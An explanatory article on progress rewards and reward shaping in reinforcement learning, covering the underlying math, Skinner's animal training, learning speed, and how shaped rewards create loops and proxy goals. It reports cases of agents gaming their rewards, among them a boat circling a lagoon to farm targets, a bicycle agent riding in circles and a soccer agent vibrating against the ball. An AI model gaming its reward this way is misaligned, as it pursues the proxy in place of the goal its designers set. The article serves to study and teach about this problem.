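# Rewarding progress toward a goal in reinforcement learning: effects on learning and the risk of proxy goals

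## What is a progress reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the outcome with a number (the reward), and training makes behavior that led to higher reward more likely. A progress reward is any reward for getting closer to a goal, whether or not the system eventually reaches it.

Suppose a robot starts ten meters from a door and has to reach it. The designer can give a reward of 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else. This is a terminal reward, and it is sparse if the robot can earn no other reward. It matches what the designer wants exactly, but a robot that starts out moving at random may never reach the door, and an attempt that stops one meter short scores the same 0 as one spent spinning in place. Alternatively, the designer can give a small progress reward for every meter the robot gets closer, so that almost any attempt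 carries some information about what to do differently. But the designer is now rewarding something other than arrival, and the robot can collect that reward without reaching the door.

### How a reward changes behavior

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, lays out the standard vocabulary. At each step the system is in some state (for the robot, where it stands and what is around it) and picks an action. The rule that picks actions is the policy, and it usually assigns probabilities to actions instead of fixing one. Adding up the rewards from one attempt gives the return, in which later rewards normally count for less:

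return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Murphy illustrates the discount with a row of squares, where entering the square at one end gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, heading for that end is worth 1 from the adjacent square, 0.9 from the square behind it and 0.81 from one further back. With γ = 0, only the adjacent square has any value. With γ = 1, a system in the middle square has no reason to prefer the short way, since it can wander off first and still collect the full reward later. So a discount slightly below 1 encourages the system to hurry even without a progress reward. But it doesn't help the system find the goal in the first place, because 0.81 is what a good policy would earn, and a system that has never reached the end has no experience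 of that reward.

In policy-gradient training, the system makes many complete attempts, or rollouts, and the training program adjusts the policy's parameters to make the actions in better rollouts more probable and those in worse rollouts less probable. To decide which rollouts count as better, the program compares their rewards with a baseline. For example, if every rollout earns either 5 or 6, using the raw reward would push all of them up, but subtracting a baseline of 5.5 pushes up only those that earned 6 and pushes down the rest. The difference between what an action or rollout earned and the baseline is called its advantage. The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its magnitude sets the size. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action.

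The same machinery trains language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a rollout is a whole answer. One common approach trains a second network to predict the baseline, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching language models mathematics, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts for the same question (64 in that paper's main run) and compares them with each other:

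Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This is group normalization. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reasoning models trained with GRPO, and the formula is still in use in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

Suppose a model tries a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so right answers get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*,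 Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update from one problem equals the standard deviation σ times a contrast between the right and wrong answers. When k of G answers are right, σ = √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

Unanimous groups are also common. Bay and Yearick calculated from the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all right or all wrong. (Among GRPO's variants, Dr. GRPO skips the division by σ, and DAPO discards the unanimous groups.) With a progress reward, eight failed attempts no longer need to have the same score.

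### Five ways to pay for progress

Rewarding progress requires a number that measures it. For the robot, that could be the fraction of the distance covered, from 0 at the start to 1 at the door. This measure can mislead if a wall stands in the way, because the straight-line distance to the door can fall as the robot drives into a dead end. Other tasks have no obvious distance to measure. Murphy gives the example of MineCLIP, a model trained on paired video and text, which scores how well recent frames of the game Minecraft match a written goal such as shearing a sheep. When a language model writes a program, the measure might be the share of tests the program passes.

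Once there is a measure, the designer still has to choose when to pay and for what:

- A level reward pays at every step for how advanced the current state is.
- A difference reward pays for the change in progress since the last step, so a retreat costs as much as the matching advance earned.
- A gains-only reward pays for advances and charges nothing for retreats.
- A milestone reward pays a fixed amount the first time the system reaches a marked stage, such as the halfway point.
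- Partial credit waits until the attempt is over and then scores the result somewhere between failure and success.

These sound like minor variations. They aren't. Let the robot cover 40% of the distance, roll back to 20%, and repeat that until its battery dies, so that its progress reads 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4. For the milestone reward, put a mark at each quarter of the distance and pay 0.25 for reaching it. Leaving out discounting, the payments come to this:

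| Form | Payments, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Gains-only | 0, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Difference | 0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Partial credit at the end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Milestone | 0, 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The robot did the same thing in every row and never got past 40%, but its total under the level reward was four times its total under the difference reward. One more trip back to 0.2 and up to 0.4 would add 0.6 to the level total, 0.2 to the gains-only total and nothing to the other three. The level total would also grow by 0.4 for every step the robot stayed still at 0.4.

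The difference reward and the final partial credit agree for a simple reason. Adding up all the changes cancels everything in between and leaves the last value minus the first. They still differ in timing. The difference reward tells the training program which move helped and which one hurt, whereas partial credit hands over one number for the whole attempt. And once later rewards count for less, the totals separate as well: with γ = 0.9, counting from the first move, the robot gets about 0.37 from the difference reward and 0.26 from partial credit. (Potential-based shaping, which pays γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) for a function Φ that rates how promising each state is, builds the discount into the payment itself.)

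The other forms also depend on the details of their rules. If the robot earns the milestone reward every time it crosses the mark, instead of only the first time, the total triples to 0.75 and the reward becomes a coarse gains-only reward. A designer could also change the gains-only reward to count only gains beyond the robot's best progress so far in that attempt. This works like a milestone reward with very closely spaced marks, and the total here would be 0.4. Under partial credit, an attempt that reached 0.9 and slid back to 0.4 scores the same as one that ended at 0.4 without ever going higher.

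Designers typically combine a progress reward with a terminal reward. For example, *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) supplemented the problem's own reward with a term for whether the agent had moved closer to the goal state.

### Skinner's shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task's own reward to guide learning. The task's reward is usually written as R and the designer's added reward as F. The system trains on R + F, but the designer still judges its performance by R alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces this practice to the animal experiments of the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

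Skinner had studied for years how rewards change what rats do, but automatic equipment had delivered the food. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, dates Skinner's first success at shaping a response by hand to 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. There, as Peterson recounts in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. They used successive approximation, which means rewarding something the animal already does that slightly resembles the target behavior, then something closer, and so on until the animal does the whole thing.

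According to Peterson, the word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, a short article for amateurs. Skinner compares the trainer to a sculptor working a lump of clay and explains how to get a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer first rewards any movement with food. Once the dog is moving around, the trainer rewards only turning toward the cupboard, then only moving nearer, and finally only movements that bring the nose close to the handle. To teach a dog to hold its head high, the trainer sights a line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then picks a higher line.

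So Skinner kept changing what he required for a reward, and after the first minute he stopped rewarding the animal for facing the cupboard. With a fixed progress reward in reinforcement learning, the requirement stays the same. A robot with a level reward gets 0.4 for standing at the 40% mark on its millionth attempt, just as it did on its first. Bahrpeyma notes that the standard theory of shaping assumes that F stays the same throughout learning, although many newer methods change it during training.

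Skinner's method depends on someone moving the standard well, so a fixed reward isn't simply a lazy version of it. Skinner warns that a trainer who withholds food for too long at the "nearer" stage may lose the turning response and have to train it again. He also describes a mother who, when busy, answers her child only when it raises its voice. She gets used to that volume, then responds only to something louder, and so trains the child to be annoying by the same procedure that taught the dog to raise its head. Withholding reward for earlier steps keeps the learner from repeating them indefinitely for reward, but it doesn't ensure that the steps lead to what the trainer wants.

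### Three questions to keep apart

People often ask whether a progress reward is "safe" or "works". It helps to separate three questions here, because it's easy to answer one with evidence about another.

The reward and the environment determine which behavior is best, whatever the learning method, and for a small enough task a designer can calculate it. In Murphy's example, a soccer player gets an extra reward for touching the ball, and touching it over and over may earn more reward than trying to win. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* gives a more extreme example in which the extra reward F is set to −R, so it always cancels the real reward R and every policy is equally good.

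Training doesn't always find the best policy under a given reward. Under the sparse reward, the robot's best policy is to go straight to the door, but training may never get it there because it has no successes to learn from. A proof about the best policy therefore doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Missing the best policy can also help the designer. A gains-only reward might give the most reward for rocking back and forth forever, but a robot that happens to discover the door early could settle into going there and never try rocking, so an observed success doesn't prove that the reward was sound. Two rewards with the same best policy can also lead to different behavior during training. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that a learner with potential-based shaping converges to the same optimal policy as an unshaped one but behaves differently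 while learning.

High reward in training is compatible with more than one goal, so it doesn't settle which goal the system will pursue in new situations. One of Skinner's demonstrations illustrates this. In 1952 the magazine *LOOK* asked him to make a Dalmatian named Agnes run up a wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall so that he could judge how high she was jumping, rewarded higher and higher jumps with meat, and had her running up the wall within twenty minutes. Peterson, who studied the photographs half a century later, suspects that the stripes had come to guide Agnes too, so that she could equally well be described as jumping for height or jumping at the highest stripe. Both descriptions predict the same jumps and the same meat on that wall. Telling them apart would have required testing Agnes on a bare wall or moving the stripes.

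## Why do progress rewards speed up learning?

A progress reward can help with exploration, because the learner gets a signal before it has ever reached the goal. It can also help with credit assignment (working out which of many actions produced a result), which is easier when the reward comes right after the action that earned it. Long tasks tend to need both kinds of help, but some tasks need only one.

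### Ten right choices in a row

In a chain of N links, the learner picks one of two moves at each link. The right move leads to the next link, and the wrong move sends the learner back to the start. The only reward is at the end of the chain. Until the learner gets there, every move earns 0, so we assume it picks at random.

Let E(k) be the average number of moves it takes to get k links in. To get one link further, the learner needs those E(k) moves plus one more, and half the time that extra move sends it back to begin again:

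E(k+1) = E(k) + 1 + ½E(k+1), so E(k+1) = 2E(k) + 2

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, or 2^(N+1) − 2 for the whole chain, so each extra link roughly doubles the wait. Ten links take 2,046 moves on average and twenty take 2,097,150. The same arithmetic applies to coin tosses, and ThatsMaths' *Twenty Heads in Succession* (2016) gives the same figure for the average wait for twenty heads in a row.

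Now suppose the learner also receives a difference reward of +1 for each link gained and −1 for each link lost. It repeats any move that has earned a positive reward at that link and still picks at random everywhere else. At a new link it needs two tries on average, one of which fails. After a failure at link k, it has to repeat the k − 1 moves it has already learned. So link k takes k + 1 moves on average, and a chain of N links takes 2 + 3 + … + (N + 1) moves, which is 65 for ten links and 230 for twenty.

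Real learners usually need more than one reward to settle on a move, so 65 is optimistic. But with progress rewards, the training needed grows with the square of the chain's length instead of doubling with every link.

### Before the first success

The chain is unusually harsh because one mistake loses all progress. Whitehead (1991) analyzed more forgiving tasks, in which an action can move the learner one step closer to the goal, move it one step further away or leave the distance unchanged. With a reward only at the goal, the time to the first success grows exponentially with the size of the task if random moves lead away more often than toward the goal, but only linearly if the two are equally common. Even when just 55% of the moves that change the distance lead away, the search time becomes impractical very quickly as the task grows. Whitehead expected harmful moves to outnumber helpful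 ones in many interesting problems, such as assembling an engine, where a robot acting at random would mostly make things worse.

Whitehead's learner used Q-learning, which keeps a number for every action in every state: an estimate of the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. When the environment is deterministic, the learner can replace the old number after each move with

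Q(state, action) = reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

If all the learner's value estimates start at 0 and the only reward is at the goal, every update before the first success replaces 0 with 0. The learner keeps no record of what it has tried, so it wanders at random.

A learner can escape this without a progress reward. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proves that a much smaller change is enough, either penalizing the learner for every action or starting its estimates at a different value. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) works through both changes. With a reward of −1 per action, a wrong move at the start of the chain lowers that move's estimate from 0 to −1. The untried move is still at 0, so the learner picks it next. Starting every estimate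 at 1 has a similar effect, because a move's estimate drops when its result is worse than estimated. With either change, the number of moves to the first success grows at worst with the cube of the number of states.

A penalty of −1 per action contains no information about where the goal is, so it isn't a progress reward. If a progress reward beats a plain goal reward in an experiment, part of the gain may come from the learner no longer repeating itself, and a step penalty might have produced that part more simply.

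These proofs assume a finite set of states that the learner can tell apart, deterministic actions, and a way to get from any state to any other. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so the bounds don't directly apply to it.

A progress reward shows the learner which actions lead toward the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no learner that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on cubic growth in the worst case, even if it builds a map as it goes. Whitehead's learner could do better because an outside critic rewarded each action that was on a shortest route and penalized the others. If the learner could also undo its mistakes, the expected learning time was proportional to the length of the solution, however large the rest of the environment was. For example, if one action in three leads closer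 to the goal, Whitehead's bound is five moves per step of the solution: two failed tries on average, two moves to undo them, and the right move.

Being able to undo mistakes matters because the learner receives criticism one move late, after it has left the state where the advice applies. Whitehead's critic was also never wrong, and a progress measure that accurate is hard to build.

### Which move earned the reward?

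Without a progress reward, a Q-learner has to reach the goal repeatedly before it learns the whole route. Suppose it first gets to the end of the ten-link chain after about 2,046 moves. The update above changes only the estimate for the last move. The learner goes back to the start with the estimates for the other nine links still at 0, and it has to get through those nine by chance before the estimate for the ninth changes. Each success passes the credit back by one link. In total, the learner needs about 4,100 moves to learn the whole chain, so assigning the credit takes about as many moves as finding the goal.

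Credit assignment can also be hard when exploration is easy. Suppose an attempt consists of ten independent choices, each worth 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, and the learner receives the total as a reward at the end. Every attempt is informative, since almost all of them score above zero. But if one attempt begins with the right choice and another with the wrong one, and the other nine choices are random in both, the attempt with the wrong beginning scores at least as well about 41% of the time. If the reward for the first choice arrives immediately, comparing that reward across the two attempts shows which choice is right.

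This works only if the learner judges the first choice mainly by the early reward. A learner that credits the first choice with the undiscounted sum of all the rewards that follow still includes the other nine points, which bring back the noise. To benefit, the learner must look only a short way ahead, discount later rewards, or subtract a good prediction of them.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a definition. A task's reward horizon is the number of moves H that a learner has to look ahead in order to identify the best next move. Formally, two conditions must hold for states that the best policy visits:

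- Solving the shorter task made up of just the next H moves gives the right first move for the full task, up to a chosen chance of error.
- The noise in the returns is limited relative to the gap between the best policy and its competitors, so that a reasonable number of trials can tell them apart.

In the ten-link chain with only a terminal reward, H is 10, so a learner at the start has 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of moves to compare. With a reward at each link, H is 1 and there are only two sequences. Laud and DeJong describe a simple algorithm that tries every policy within the horizon, fixes the best first move and goes on to the next state. The work required grows exponentially with H and slightly faster than linearly with the number of states a good policy visits, but it doesn't depend on the total number of states in the environment. The algorithm must be given H in advance, and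 the proof covers only this algorithm, not the methods people normally use.

So they also ran ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping reward that had worked well in their earlier research and varied only how often the learner received it. Averaged over ten runs, this is how long the walker took to reach a distance of 11 meters:

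| When the shaping reward arrived | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Averaged over every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Averaged over every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

This is good evidence for the credit-assignment benefit in particular, since the three shaped versions used the same measure of progress and differed in delay. (Averaging also blurs the signal, so delay may not account for all of the difference.)

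### Ruling out places to look

A learner with a rough idea of how good each state is can also avoid searching parts of the environment. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects sample complexity, the amount of experience a learner needs. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that keeps a table of where each action has led and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Their version also receives an estimate Ṽ of the best return available from each state, and a factor β such that the true best return is never more than βṼ. It scales the bonuses by Ṽ and caps its own estimate for each state at βṼ.

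Suppose the best return from a junction is 10, and Ṽ is 4 for the state to the right. If β is 1.5, going right can be worth at most β × Ṽ = 6, so after a few visits the learner stops going there and never has to explore the states beyond. If β is 3, the limit is 12, and the learner has to explore the right side to find out what it is worth. Gupta and colleagues proved that the main part of the learner's regret (the return it loses while learning, compared with the best policy) grows with the number of states that the estimate fails to rule out, rather than the total number of states.

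In simulated mazes, progress rewards sped up learning a lot in a corridor with the learner in the middle, the goal on the left and a long useless stretch on the right. They helped much less in a corridor with only one way to go, where the learner had little to rule out.

Gupta and colleagues used Ṽ in the bonuses and caps, so their result is not a theorem about adding a progress reward to the task's reward. For the experiments, they made Ṽ by multiplying each of the true best returns by a random factor, which a designer can't do without already knowing the solution.

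### Eight reward schemes on planning problems

In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward with the best mathematical properties also trains best. They used nine families of puzzles from the 2023 International Planning Competition, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries. They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy, and kept the network and settings the same. They measured progress as the number of subgoals satisfied in the current state.

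A difference reward with a small step penalty that fades over time is designed to rank attempts first by the most subgoals satisfied at any point, and then by length, with shorter attempts ahead. Most standard reward schemes break this order in some cases. With the fading penalty, the penalties for an attempt of any length add up to less than the value of one subgoal, so saving steps can never outweigh satisfying another subgoal.

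| Scheme | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping added to the end score | 41.6% |
| End score: subgoals satisfied in the final state | 40.4% |
| Difference reward | 39.5% |
| End score minus a fixed cost per step | 39.1% |
| Order-preserving difference reward | 38.9% |
| Difference reward minus a fixed cost per step | 38.6% |
| Gains beyond the best count so far | 32.6% |
| Change divided by the current count | 28.1% |

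The order-preserving reward came fifth, but the top six schemes are within three points of each other, and three runs per scheme are too few to tell us much about their exact order. The bottom two are clearly worse. The reward for new bests did especially badly on the Transport puzzles, where agents trained with it solved 31%, compared with 71% for the ordinary difference reward.

One reason for the disappointing result is that the order of total returns determines which behavior is best, but not how fast PPO finds it. Shuhailo and colleagues also point out that many steps in these puzzles don't satisfy any new subgoal, so the ordered reward often does little to distinguish one move from another.

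Their paper concludes that common shaping strategies don't consistently beat sparse rewards, but the sparse reward it used was an end score that counts the subgoals satisfied in the final state, which can give unfinished attempts partial credit. None of the eight schemes rewarded only complete success. The experiment therefore compares ways of rewarding progress, and can't show how PPO would have done without any information about progress. It also measured performance on the training puzzles, not new ones.

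### When the benefit disappears

A progress measure can penalize moves that lead toward the goal. Suppose a robot is in a dead end with the exit 2 meters ahead, behind a wall. To get out, it has to back up 5 meters, go around the end of the wall and drive 7 meters forward. If each move covers a meter and we ignore the sideways step, a difference reward for straight-line distance gives the robot −1 for each of the first five moves, though they are correct, and +1 for each of the next seven. Without discounting, its total reward first rises above zero on move 11, one move before the exit, so the progress reward hardly reduces how far ahead the learner has to look. A learner that looks only a few moves ahead will go back into the dead end, whereas with only a terminal reward it could still wander out.

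Measuring distance along the actual route would fix this, since every correct move would then earn 1, but it requires knowing the route. Gupta and colleagues found that only very inaccurate estimates did much harm in an open grid, because there were many ways to reach the goal. In corridors, where there were few, poor estimates along the route slowed learning significantly.

The exploration benefit also shrinks when success is already common. Two links of the chain take 6 moves at random and 5 with the progress reward, which hardly justifies designing one. In language models, a progress reward adds the most when every rollout in a group fails, and much less when some already succeed. It may even hinder learning then, for example if the model keeps producing half-right answers instead of fully correct ones. The credit-assignment benefit can last longer, because even when a robot succeeds half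 the time, the reward for success may still not identify which of its 30 moves led to it.

### What happens if all the rewards are ten times larger?

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every return by 10, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But in plain policy-gradient training, it acts like multiplying the learning rate by 10, and updates that were a reasonable size can overshoot. Dividing every reward by 10 can make learning very slow.

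Group normalization removes this effect because the standard deviation is also ten times larger, so the factor cancels. Shuhailo and colleagues likewise normalized the advantages within each small batch. But the network that predicts the baseline still has to learn to predict larger numbers.

The scale of the rewards can also affect exploration. Whitehead mentions a common rule that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T sets the amount of randomness. With T = 1 and two actions whose estimates differ by 1, the learner picks the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 widens the gap to 10, and the learner then picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time, so it almost never tries the other.

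All of this assumes that the designer multiplies every reward by the same number. Multiplying only the progress reward changes how much progress is worth compared with reaching the goal, which can change which behavior is best.

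## When does collecting progress pay better than reaching the goal?

Even if training always finds the policy with the highest expected return, the system may never reach the goal. Reaching the goal usually ends the attempt, so the system can't collect any more progress rewards. It will therefore reach the goal only if the reward for doing so makes up for the progress rewards it would lose.

A system can keep collecting reward by going around a loop if moving forward adds more reward than moving back takes away. Under some reward functions, it can keep collecting reward without moving.

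### Agents that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. It earned reward on the roughly half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their diagnosis that the reward function encouraged this behavior, which means the learning algorithm was working correctly.

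The soccer player that earns more reward by touching the ball than by trying to win comes from a 1999 paper on reward shaping by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), describe how the agent "vibrates" against the ball. This loop is about as short as possible, because the agent only has to lose contact with the ball and touch it again. Parr gives no reward sizes, so we can't work out how large the reward for a goal would have had to be to make scoring worthwhile.

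OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would try to finish first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward getting around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not earn that many points.

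The progress reward here was the game's own score, not something OpenAI had added to a sound reward. It worked like a milestone reward that the player can earn repeatedly. If each target had given points only once, the agent could have scored three times in the lagoon and would then have had to go elsewhere for more.

### What is a loop worth?

The robot starts five steps from the door. It earns a reward of 1 for each step toward the door, 0 for each step away, and 10 for reaching the door, which ends the attempt. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

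If the robot steps forward and back forever, it earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

If it walks straight to the door, it earns 1 on each of five steps, and the door's reward arrives with the fifth:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + 10γ⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5

So the loop is worth more than three times as much as the direct walk. The reward at the door would have to be about 47.2 for the two to be equal.

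However, the robot can do better by walking four steps toward the door, collecting 1 each time, and then stepping back and forth right in front of it. That is worth 51.7. Whether finishing also beats this loop depends on the robot's options when it is one step from the door. Finishing gives 1 plus the door's reward. Stepping back gives 0 now, 1 on the next step, 0 after that and so on, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²) ≈ 49.7. The door's reward therefore has to be more than 48.7. If it were 48, the best policy would be to walk up to the door and step back and forth in front of it forever.

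This threshold doesn't depend on how far away the robot starts, but it depends heavily on the discount:

| Discount factor γ | Goal reward needed to make finishing best |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 498.7 |
| 1 | No amount is enough |

The threshold also scales with the progress reward. If each step toward the door gave a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, the reward for reaching the door would need to be only about 4.9 at γ = 0.99.

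Discounting more steeply fixes the problem in short tasks. In long tasks it makes the goal worth too little: at γ = 0.9, a goal 100 steps away keeps only about 0.003% of its value, so the terminal reward has almost no influence at the start. Long tasks therefore need a γ close to 1, where loops are worth the most.

A time limit doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose there is no discounting, the attempt ends after 1,000 steps, and the robot can tell how much time is left. It can spend 999 steps on 502 moves forward and 497 back, and walk through the door just before time runs out. That pays 502 plus the door's reward, whereas going straight there pays 5 plus the door's reward. The first total is larger no matter how much the door pays. (In practice, the risk of missing the deadline would make the robot leave earlier.)

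A large enough penalty for each step can remove the incentive to loop. In an example from Klassen, each move has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving in the right direction. Without discounting, a step forward and a step back earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever eventually earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 2, a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −1, exactly as under a difference reward, so the round trip earns nothing.

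More generally, a designer can look for this problem by adding up the extra rewards around each loop. Parr notes that without discounting, each sum should be zero, which potential-based shaping guarantees.

Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, limited the total credit a program could earn for progress. They evolved programs to play simulated soccer, keeping and recombining those with better scores. A program got credit for approaching the ball and for kicking it, but approaching counted in thousandths of a point, kicking in hundredths and goals in whole points. Each kind of success was worth more than all the lesser kinds combined, so no amount of kicking could earn as much as a goal. Their team ranked in the middle at the RoboCup-98 competition, with one win, one loss and one draw. They didn't report a version without the limits, so we don't know how much the limits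 contributed to this result.

### Do learners find the loop?

This arithmetic identifies the best policy, but a real learner might not find it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested this in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, using a simplified version of the bicycle problem. Their agent started in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid and received a reward for reaching the opposite corner. It also received a reward of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. The discount factor was 0.99.

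With these numbers, the progress rewards are worth a little over 30 along the shortest route and about 50 for going back and forth. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as training continued, because it learned to go back and forth instead.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried a task in which the agent had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for as long as possible. The agent got an extra reward for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This extra reward did less damage than the one in the grid, because looping does less harm when the task is to keep going, but it still changed which behavior was best. A perfectly upright pole never leans, so it earns no extra reward, and the agent can do better by letting the pole wobble.

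### Getting paid to stay put

A difference reward removes the loop by penalizing the robot for moving back. A level reward creates another problem, because the robot receives it even while standing still. Suppose the robot is one step from the door and gets 0.8 per step for having covered 80% of the distance. With γ = 0.99, staying there forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80, so the reward for entering must exceed 80 to make the robot go in. The conflict arises because the robot can stay near the door but not at it. If it could stay at the door and collect 1 per step, that would be worth 100, and going in would be the better choice.

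*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes this situation and distinguishes the reward of a state from its value, which is the best return available from that state. Standing one step from the door has a high value but no reward of its own. A designer who rewards the robot for standing there is treating value as if it were reward.

To measure how far a proxy reward does this, let r be the true reward, V* the value and r̂ the proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β such that

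c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. For example, β = 0.1 means that the proxy is nine parts true reward and one part value. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the proxy. They don't change which policy is best here, because the task never ends and Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step. (In an endless task the total reward can be infinite, so V* counts how far the rewards run above or below the best achievable average.)

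Their example has three states:

- The common state pays 0. At each step the system can stay or try to move on, and trying succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental goal pays −1. The system can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the terminal goal, which always succeeds.
- The terminal goal pays a large reward M, and then the system always goes back to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a system that always tries to move on spends 100 steps on average in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns −1 + 100 = 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. The general formula for this average is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst possible average is −1, from going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

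Now suppose the designer gets the reward right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where the proxy pays x instead of −1. Always moving on earns an average proxy reward of (100 + x)/102, and staying at the instrumental goal earns x:

| Proxy reward x | Always moving on | Staying at the instrumental goal | True average of whichever policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
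| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | −1 |

Staying earns more proxy reward than reaching the goal once x exceeds about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the terminal goal's reward. As x crosses this threshold, the best policy under the proxy switches from the best possible policy under the true reward to the worst, with no gradual decline to warn the designer.

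The result is this sensitive because the terminal goal is hard to revisit. After leaving the instrumental goal, the system spends about 100 steps in the common state before it gets another chance at any reward. If the attempt to move on succeeded half the time (ε = 0.5), the proxy reward at the instrumental goal would have to exceed 33 for staying there to be best.

### How little conflation is enough?

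With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because it is one step from a reward of 100. Even a small fraction of that difference is a large reward if the agent receives it at every step. If β = 0.03 and we set the common state's value to 0, the proxy gives a reward of about 1.9 at the instrumental goal and about 100 at the terminal goal. The agent then receives about 1.9 per step if it stays at the instrumental goal and about 1.0 per step if it moves on. Staying gives more reward once β passes a threshold just above 0.02.

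Staying yields a reward of about βM − 1 per step and moving on yields about εM, so staying yields more once β exceeds roughly ε + 1/M. Making the terminal goal more rewarding doesn't help, because it also makes the instrumental goal more valuable.

The paper's first theorem generalizes this. For any minimum degree of conflation β above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1. The proof by Marklund and colleagues uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.03, the proof needs M above 10,000, although the calculation above shows that 100 can be enough.

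They identify two properties of the example that make it so sensitive:

- Some state has a high reward, but the system can't visit it often.
- Some other state has a high value and the system can visit it often, but its true reward is well below average.

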